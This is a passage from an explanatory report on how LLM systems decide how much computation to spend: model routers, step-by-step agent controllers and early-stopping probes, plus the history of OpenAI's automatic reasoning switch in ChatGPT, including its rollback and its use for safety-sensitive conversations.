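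Routers go out of date as models and prices change. If the router keeps cost separate from predicted accuracy, as in the formula above, the developer can account for a new price by changing one number. An updated model is harder to handle because the router's predictions describe the old version. Xue and colleagues estimate that adding a model to their router takes less than $50 in model calls and about half an hour of training. That is cheap for one model, but the developer has to notice that an update is due.

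The queries can also change, and a router trained on last year's customer questions may choose the wrong model for questions about a new product. Xue and colleagues trained their router on science, technology and mathematics questions. When tested on other subjects, it still matched the strongest model at 26% of its cost, while the next-best router needed 56%. Qin and colleagues' router keeps learning from the tasks it handles, but it gets results only from the model it chose, so it could miss an improvement in a model it rarely calls. A developer can guard against this by occasionally sending a few random queries to every model and comparing the results with the router's predictions.

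## Control decisions during a long agent run

DOVA's gate and most routers decide before the work begins, which is enough for a question that takes one or two steps. On a longer task, the best next step depends on earlier results, which aren't available when the gate decides. Suppose an agent searches for a list of this year's crewed launches. If the list it finds is six months old, it should search again, but if the list is from yesterday, it should go straight to counting days.

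A model's later judgements of a task also differ from its first, and they are not always more accurate. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, then asked each model after every turn how much more budget it needed, or whether the task had become impossible. On a box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.0% at telling feasible runs from impossible ones on the first turn and 61.9% over all turns. On software bugs, Qwen3-235B scored 47.6% on the first turn but only 35.1% over all turns.

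### Scoring five possible actions

In March 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, proposed making each of these decisions with a formula. Before every step, their controller chooses among five actions: answer, search for documents, call another tool, check the current answer, or stop. It gives each action *a* the score

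$$U(a) = \text{Gain}(a) - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost}(a) - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty}(a) - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy}(a)$$

Gain is how much the action should help, and uncertainty is the model's lack of confidence that it has enough evidence. The language model estimates both on a scale from 0 to 1. Step cost roughly approximates the tokens and time the action uses, and redundancy is how closely the action repeats an earlier one. Developers can adjust the weights λ to make the agent use fewer tokens and less time or be more thorough.

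Suppose, as an invented example, that all the weights are 0.5. A new search has a gain of 0.6, a cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so it scores 0.35. Answering now has a gain of 0.5, a cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6, so it scores 0.15, and the agent searches. If the search would nearly repeat an earlier one, with a redundancy of 0.8, its score drops to −0.05 and the agent answers instead.

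Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 200 HotpotQA questions with a single search tool. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 1:

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.072 | 93 |
| Always search once | 0.163 | 451 |
| Always search twice | 0.170 | 514 |
| ReAct loop | 0.266 | 547 |
| Controller | 0.236 | 1,294 |
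| Controller that also detects paraphrased repeats | 0.237 | 1,157 |

The plain ReAct loop gave better answers than the controller with less than half the tokens. With 200 questions, the difference in F1 could be partly chance, but the difference in tokens is far too large for that. The controller averaged only 1.56 searches per question, and a fixed workflow with two searches used 514 tokens, so most of the controller's tokens probably went on the prompts that score the actions. When searching uses so few tokens, a gate that decides whether to search is worth running only if it uses almost none itself.

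The 10.6% saving that Liu and colleagues report is the difference between the last two rows, which compare the controller with its earlier version. The newer version still used more than twice as many tokens as ReAct and took 18% longer than the earlier one.

The model's estimates were also only weakly correlated with answer quality. The correlation with the final answer's F1 was 0.148 for estimated gain and 0.013, practically zero, for uncertainty. The formula lets a developer look up which term led to an action, but such weak estimates can't show whether the action was a good idea. The controller does limit the agent's token use, though. Without the stop control, the agent used 2,717 tokens and reached an F1 of 0.262.

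### Four stages and an unproved lemma

Dahal and colleagues put much more computation into each decision. The controller in their Meta-Reasoning Agent, which Meta published in September 2026, delegates all work on the problem to workers, each of which is either a single model call or a coding agent. The system stores everything the workers write, and the controller carries only a short set of notes from one decision to the next.

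Suppose a worker has returned a proof that looks sound but relies on a lemma, an intermediate claim, that nobody has proved. The controller goes through four stages:

1. *Assess*: it reads the proof and notes that the main argument is promising but the lemma is unproved.
2. *Propose*: it lists possible next steps, such as proving the lemma, looking for a counterexample, or trying another approach. It doesn't see the remaining budget yet, so it has no reason to leave out expensive options.
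3. *Evaluate*: it now sees the budget and rates each option's value as high, medium or low. Checking the lemma may be worth more than another full attempt, because the argument fails without it.
4. *Dispatch*: it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which stored work they receive. A worker checking the lemma gets the proof, while one trying a new approach might get nothing.

If a worker finds a counterexample, the next cycle starts from that result, and the controller will probably favor another approach.

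Each cycle uses about four calls before any worker starts, and these come from the budget that the controller and workers share. On a proof, each worker is one call, so a cycle with two workers uses about two-thirds of its calls on control.

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same workers and budget. It chooses each action in a single call, using the full history of the run.

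### More accuracy for more calls

At the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Each cell gives the score with direct control, then with the four stages:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 olympiad-style proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced) | 82.7%, 91.3% | 93.3%, 94.6% | 78.0%, 80.2% |
| 120 visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5%, 84.2% | 75.8%, 79.2% | 77.5%, 80.0% |
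| 507 long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5%, 62.7% | 64.7%, 65.1% | 65.3%, 66.5% |
| 200 programs to rebuild (ProgramBench) | 46.9%, 48.7% | 63.7%, 71.5% | 65.3%, 67.2% |

The budget was 1,200 calls per task on ProgramBench and 100 on the other tests. Twelve wins out of twelve would be very unlikely if the designs were equally good, but some margins are tiny, such as GPT-5.5's gain of about two problems on LongCoT-mini.

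With only 400 calls on ProgramBench, the overhead of the four stages outweighed their benefit for Opus 4.8, which scored 56.6% with them and 62.7% with direct control. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with the four stages at that call limit.

The design doesn't reduce the number of calls either. At the 1,200-call limit, the Meta-Reasoning Agent used between 89% and 101% of its allowance, depending on the model. Usage can exceed 100% because workers already running when the budget runs out can finish. Direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18% of the allowance, or 216 calls, so the gain of 7.8 points took roughly five times as many calls. The prompts encourage this high usage by making the controller continue by default when it is unsure whether to stop.

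The controller may be making better decisions or simply working for longer. Under direct control, Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points when its budget grew and it went from 376 calls to 768. But *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, suggests that persistence matters a great deal. It introduces MIRA, in which one model decides what to investigate and a fresh coding agent carries out each investigation. On the same 30 proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% by itself and 100% within MIRA. When the researchers forced the baselines to keep going until they had written as many tokens as MIRA, most of the gap disappeared.

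MIRA's remaining advantage was concentrated in four problems. On those problems, the baselines mostly extended or repaired their existing approach, while MIRA more often tried a different one. Across all the proofs, GPT-5.5 on its own kept the same approach in 96% of consecutive steps, compared with 77% for MIRA. So better decisions seem to help, but on fewer problems than one would expect from the headline scores.

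Samanta and colleagues also trained a smaller model to make these decisions, without changing the agents that carry them out. After training, it solved 60 of 100 symbolic regression problems, up from 50, and 10 physics problems, up from 8. On a third set, about finding causes in data, it solved 48 problems, down from 76. A model trained to make these decisions only on other kinds of task solved 84 problems in that third set, which suggests that the results of such training are still hard to predict.

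It is also unclear which part of the Meta-Reasoning Agent is responsible for its gains. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the short notes and the controller's access to memory all at once, and did not test them separately. Under direct control, the history passed a million characters on the longest proofs, and models have trouble finding what they need in a history that long. The short notes might therefore account for much of the improvement, even without the four stages.

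### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

An agent can fail because it never produces a right answer, or because it produces one but submits a wrong one instead. Dahal and colleagues call the share of runs that contain a right answer *coverage*. If 80% of runs contain a right answer and the agent submits it in 90% of those, it succeeds in 72% of runs.

The four-stage controller mostly improved coverage, which rose with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 percentage points on the proofs and 10 on LongCoT-mini. Its effect on the final choice was mixed. With GPT-5.5 on the visual puzzles, its submissions were right 11 points more often than a random pick from the run's last candidates, compared with 3 points for direct control. With Gemini on LongCoT-mini, direct control did slightly better by this measure.

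Recognizing a right answer depends on monitoring. On Gemini's proofs, the controller judged the workers' answers much better than the workers did, with a type-2 AUC of 0.88 against 0.55. In the assess stage, the controller reads a finished proof with instructions to look for gaps, and it has more computation for this. The difference was smaller for the other two models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

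Checking can also hurt performance. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at the runs suggested that repeated checking had led it to abandon correct answers.

### Good judgement, wasted checks

A controller that is cheap and ranks answers well can still raise the total cost. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, added a small decision model called Jev to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and worked in a computer terminal. The software consulted Jev every ten steps, after repeated failures, when the agent made no progress, and when the agent asked to finish. Jev could let the agent continue, abandon the run, or advise the agent to investigate, recover, or verify its work.

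Vats compared Jev with fixed rules, with a small language model and with a placebo, which chose at random using the frequencies of Jev's choices in earlier runs. Each version made three attempts at 21 tasks:

| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
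| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

In a task-by-task cost comparison, Jev made the agent 19% more expensive without raising the pass rate. Jev's own calls were only 0.11% of the spending, and the extra money went on the longer runs that followed its advice.

When Vats replayed 53 requests to finish from runs without a controller, Jev predicted success with an AUROC of 0.78. But its average estimate of the chance that a run was complete was only 50%, while 87% of the runs had passed. It would have sent 29 back for checking, 23 of which were already correct. A lower acceptance threshold would avoid many of these checks, though even the runs Jev scored lowest were usually correct.

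The placebo is an inexact control because its choices came from a small earlier sample in which Jev asked for verification less often. It may therefore have cost less partly because it requested fewer checks. With 21 tasks, the pass rates are also too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The clearest result is that no controller abandoned any of the 315 runs, even though abandoning a run was the only action designed to save money. On one task, all 15 attempts failed, and each continued until it hit the time or spending limit.

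### Agents that don't give up

Agents often keep using a tool even when they can tell that it isn't helping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When asked, the agents labeled 97% to 100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until their budget ran out.

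Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions but answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer there, it was right on 114. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this was a failure of control despite working monitoring.

Prompts didn't reliably stop the models from repeatedly calling a broken tool. When the smaller models were told they had eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth. When told they had sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth, making about twice as many calls to the broken tool with no gain in accuracy. A software rule that left answering as the only option after five useless results worked for every model. The rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8% across a mix of working, failing and recovering search tools.

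Software can act in the same way on a model's own verdict about whether the task is feasible. On runs that failed, the models that Lin and colleagues tested still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping at the first "impossible" verdict would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. These savings leave out the tokens needed to ask the model after every turn, so a working system would save less.

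Linear probes can detect a failing run early and with little computation. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained them on the activations of three small models playing a crafting game and shopping in a simulated store. A probe checked the run after each of the first six rounds and could end it. If each check let through 98% of the runs that would succeed, the six together could still stop as many as 12% of them. The researchers therefore set the thresholds jointly, to keep 90% of successful runs across all six checks.

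This saved between 25% and 60% of all generated tokens when the target was to keep 90% of successes, and between 14% and 45% when the target was 95%. Canceling a random tenth of runs before they started would also keep 90% of successes, but would save only about 10% of the tokens.

Developers without access to activations must rely on outward signs. *AgentStop* (2026) uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens, the length of each step and the overlap between steps, which can reveal a loop. Ruan and colleagues found that similar signs were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth round, by which time over a third of the runs had finished.

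### Agents that stop too soon

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised a ReAct agent's limit from 30 searches to 100, but its average score rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. Showing the agent its remaining budget after every step helped. With a limit of 10 searches, the agent that saw its budget answered 12.8% of a set of very hard questions correctly. This was about the same as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. It was 2.5 points more accurate than the ordinary agent with a limit of 10, but cost 31% more.

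An agent that stops early on a research or engineering task lasting hours can leave most of its allotted time unused. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 665 runs on AutoLab, a benchmark that scores an agent's work during the run. Agents ended 66% of these runs themselves, typically after about a third of the time allowed. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on average.

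The simplest remedy is to start a new run whenever the agent quits and keep the best result. Replaying the recorded runs under this rule added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks, mostly by using time the agents had left. For GPT-5.5, which usually quit after a fifth of its time, the gain on AutoLab was 13.4 points. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 used only 18% of its calls under direct control. Dahal and colleagues did not test restarts there, so part of their improvement with GPT-5.5 may come from preventing it from quitting early.

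A lack of recent improvement is a poor reason to restart a run. The value of continuing is the chance of another improvement multiplied by its likely size, minus the value of the time used. Zheng and colleagues found that a long stretch without progress lowers the chance of another improvement but has no detectable effect on its size. The size depends on *headroom*, which is how far the run is below the score that other runs reach on the task. Two runs by the same model on the same task had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points went on to gain 22.7 points, and the run at 91 gained 1.0.

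A controller that stopped runs based on headroom and elapsed time scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best simple rules, while using half of a task's budget on average. The gains were 2.6 and 1.2 points when the controller used time since the last improvement instead of headroom. These figures also come from replays, which assume that agents would behave the same way under a shorter time limit.

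Measuring headroom requires a score for each submission and other models' results on the same task. A company that runs the same benchmark every month has this data, but an assistant like DOVA doesn't when a user asks a new question, so it would have to estimate how much its answer could improve.

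## Automatic reasoning switches in commercial products

OpenAI has probably run the largest public trial of an automatic gate, in ChatGPT. In August 2025, it added a router that chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. Four months later, the company removed automatic switching for users on the free and cheapest plans, and in September 2026 it did the same for individual subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans. Most research on gates measures token use and accuracy, but OpenAI also had to keep customers who didn't like to wait.

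### What the GPT-5 router looked at

GPT-5 launched as a family of models with a router that chose among them. According to OpenAI, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". The company kept training the router on data from real use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

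Unlike DOVA's length rule, this router could learn from its mistakes. But the signals OpenAI names, which may not be a complete list, don't measure the cost of producing an answer or the time it takes. Training on those signals alone would not discourage reasoning that helps only slightly. Manual switches are also biased evidence, because they come only from people who know they can switch.

Few people used reasoning models before GPT-5. On August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures that Willison (2025) quotes on his technology blog. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures count people, not messages, so a user who got one reasoned answer counts the same as one who got fifty. They also include people who chose reasoning themselves, and they cover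 only the first few days after GPT-5's release.

Altman's figures show an increase in reasoning rather than a saving. A gate saves money compared with reasoning on every query, but free users had almost never used reasoning, so a gate could only add to the cost of serving them. Suppose a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a direct one, and a router raises the share of reasoned answers from 0.5% to 5% of messages. The average cost per message then rises by 39%. The extra reasoning may still be worthwhile if it improves enough answers, but OpenAI gave no figures on how many improved.

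### Complaints at launch

The router failed almost immediately. On August 8, Altman said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust when the router chose reasoning, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to request reasoning manually.

Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users also resented losing control and that some suspected the company of misleading them. One startup founder told her: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, believed but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other.

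Some of the anger was about problems that even a perfect router would not have solved. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, which many users were attached to, when it launched GPT-5. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought people were upset mainly because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. By August 12, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-4o was back for paying users, and people could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

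### Waiting time as a cost

Some users who selected reasoning manually found it too slow, so in September 2025 OpenAI added a control for thinking time and made a shorter setting, Standard, the default. It shortened Standard again in January and February 2026, saying that users preferred faster responses. The January change also shortened the longer setting, Extended, by mistake, and people who selected it got less reasoning for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored it on February 4.

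Waiting can easily cost more than the tokens. Someone who values their time at $15 an hour loses 25 cents in a minute. If the model writes 4,000 reasoning tokens in that minute, at an assumed price of $10 per million, they cost 4 cents. (Many people do something else while they wait, so 25 cents is closer to an upper limit.)

Reasoning also affects users and OpenAI differently. ChatGPT users don't pay by the message, so for them the main drawback is the wait, though reasoning also uses some of their usage allowance. OpenAI pays for the computation, and it also loses if people give up waiting and use the service less. A user and the company could therefore want different decisions on the same question, even if they agreed on how much reasoning would improve the answer.

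### The removal for free users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for the Free plan and for Go, a low-cost subscription. Users on these plans would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. The company said the change was "to maximize choice".

WIRED reported other reasons for the rollback, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had lowered the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told the magazine that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

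Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money, on the assumption that many free users would never check which model they were using. This is an outsider's inference, but Altman's figures support the assumption about users. When free users had to select reasoning themselves, fewer than 1% did so on a given day.

### From default to option to retirement

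Plus and Pro subscribers kept the switch for another nine months, but OpenAI made it less prominent on March 17, 2026, by moving Auto into a settings menu as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June, OpenAI renamed the reasoning levels, and users could choose whether Instant would move up to Medium for questions that needed more reasoning. They could not always tell when a switch had happened because, as OpenAI explained for GPT-5.5, ChatGPT might not display brief reasoning.

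OpenAI was also merging its fast and reasoning models, as it had planned when it launched the router. By November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant was doing some light reasoning on harder questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the change in August 2026, when a single model began to handle both instant and reasoned replies for Plus and Pro users, with a slider for the amount of thought. OpenAI wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking more time, not like a different model with its own tone.

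This should have made automatic switching less jarring. Less than six weeks later, however, on September 14, OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro users worldwide. Each plan now works as follows, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and its separate pages on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*:

| Plan | Does Instant move up by itself for hard questions? | How users ask for more reasoning |
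|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Think button |
| Plus | No | Medium or High |
| Pro | No | Medium, High, Extra High or a Pro model |
| Business | Yes, with a setting to control it | Medium, High, Extra High or a Pro model |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for medical routing | Whichever levels the workspace allows |

(OpenAI's own pages disagree on whether Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna or the newer GPT-6 Luna.)

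OpenAI still automates some decisions that make answers faster, though it has stopped automating one that made them slower. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro is switched to GPT-5.6 at Medium. In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced Fast answers, which gives a quicker reply to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. These replies don't use the user's past chats or saved memories, and users can turn the feature off.

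### Switching for safety

In September 2025, OpenAI also began using this mechanism for sensitive and emotional conversations, in which ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to respond with extra care. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decided message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

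Here the gate checks for signs that the user is at risk, rather than for questions that are hard to answer. A router that assessed only difficulty would probably leave "I can't do this anymore" with the fast model, because the sentence is easy to reply to.

The balance of errors is also different. An unneeded switch delays the reply by a few seconds and may bring an unwelcome change of tone, but a missed one could leave someone in a crisis with a bad reply. The gate should therefore switch even when the risk is fairly small, which leads to many false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a person in acute distress, and the gate catches 95% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it switches 95 that need it and 999 that don't. Over nine-tenths of the switches are unnecessary, but the gate is still worth having if a missed message is at least 11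 times as bad as a needless switch, and it is surely far worse than that. False alarms will still annoy users, though, and Turley wrote his post in response to strong reactions from people who had been using GPT-4o.

More reasoning isn't always safer. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and reported that it now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending conversations with distressed users to Instant so that they would get help sooner. The Decoder and Gizmodo describe the December removal as ending the transfer of these users to a reasoning model. If the October arrangement was still in place, most of those transfers had already stopped, and the removal changed less than the two outlets suggest.

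When OpenAI retired automatic reasoning for Plus and Pro, it noted that ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. On Enterprise and Edu plans, older models may also reroute requests for safety or for personal finance features. A manual control can't replace safety switching, because a person in distress is unlikely to stop and choose a more suitable model.

### What developers choose for themselves

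Developers who use these models through an API, the interface their software sends requests to, have more direct control. OpenAI gave them the GPT-5 reasoning models without the router, and they set the effort level themselves. OpenAI says the default for GPT-6.1 Sol is "medium".

Anthropic also has developers set an effort level and lets Claude adapt its reasoning to each request. According to maju-tech's programming blog post *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), Claude's effort level affects its reasoning, visible text and tool calls together, while OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning and answer length.

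With OpenAI's models, a developer can ask for a detailed answer while keeping reasoning low. Lowering Claude's effort may shorten the answer and reduce tool calls as well as reasoning. This helps if the agent overuses its tools, but a developer who only wanted to cut reasoning should check that the agent still runs the searches it needs.

Effort levels also don't carry over well from one model to the next. GPT-5 had four levels, starting at "minimal", and GPT-5.5 has five, starting at "none". OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that thinking times are not directly comparable across models, because it tunes each one separately. At least developers bear most of the costs themselves, since they pay for the tokens and lose customers if their product is slow.

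### Why OpenAI retreated

User control, the reason OpenAI gave in December, is the least convincing reason for removing automatic switching. Free users could already select Thinking by hand, so the removal took an option away from them. Plus and Pro users could already turn automatic switching off by the time OpenAI retired it in September. Some people who pick Instant may dislike a system that overrides their choice, but an off switch solves that problem without removing the feature for everyone else.

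Poor routing probably played a part. The launch failure is well documented, and OpenAI's comment about waiting for better technology suggests that the router was still not good enough in December. That would not be unusual, since most routers gain little over the best single model in benchmarks. But OpenAI's announcements of the two removals include no error rates, so it isn't clear how often the router chose badly.

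The router could also have become less useful, even if it worked as well as before, because instant answers improved. If they contain fewer errors, reasoning has fewer to correct, and users gain less from waiting for it. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, replies with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests compared models, not replies with and without switching.

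Waiting time and serving cost are the hardest to separate, because more reasoning increases both. OpenAI first removed the switch for the users who paid it least. That fits a concern about cost, since Plus subscribers wait just as long as free users. However, Plus subscribers were far more likely to choose reasoning before the router existed, so they may mind the wait less. The claim that waiting reduced daily use comes from a single anonymous source. OpenAI's repeated cuts to thinking time fit that claim, but they also saved computation.

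None of these explanations fully explains why OpenAI kept automatic switching on the Business plan. If it were too slow or too inaccurate, OpenAI would have little reason to keep it there. Automatic reasoning on that plan can use up the customer's reasoning allowance, which limits what OpenAI spends, so cost may explain the exception. People at work may also be more willing to wait for a better answer.

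Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to the answer as it finds more. This shortens the wait but doesn't make the reasoning cheaper. If waiting was the main problem, OpenAI now has much less reason to leave automatic switching off for Plus and Pro. If automatic switching stays off anyway, cost or poor routing becomes the more likely explanation.
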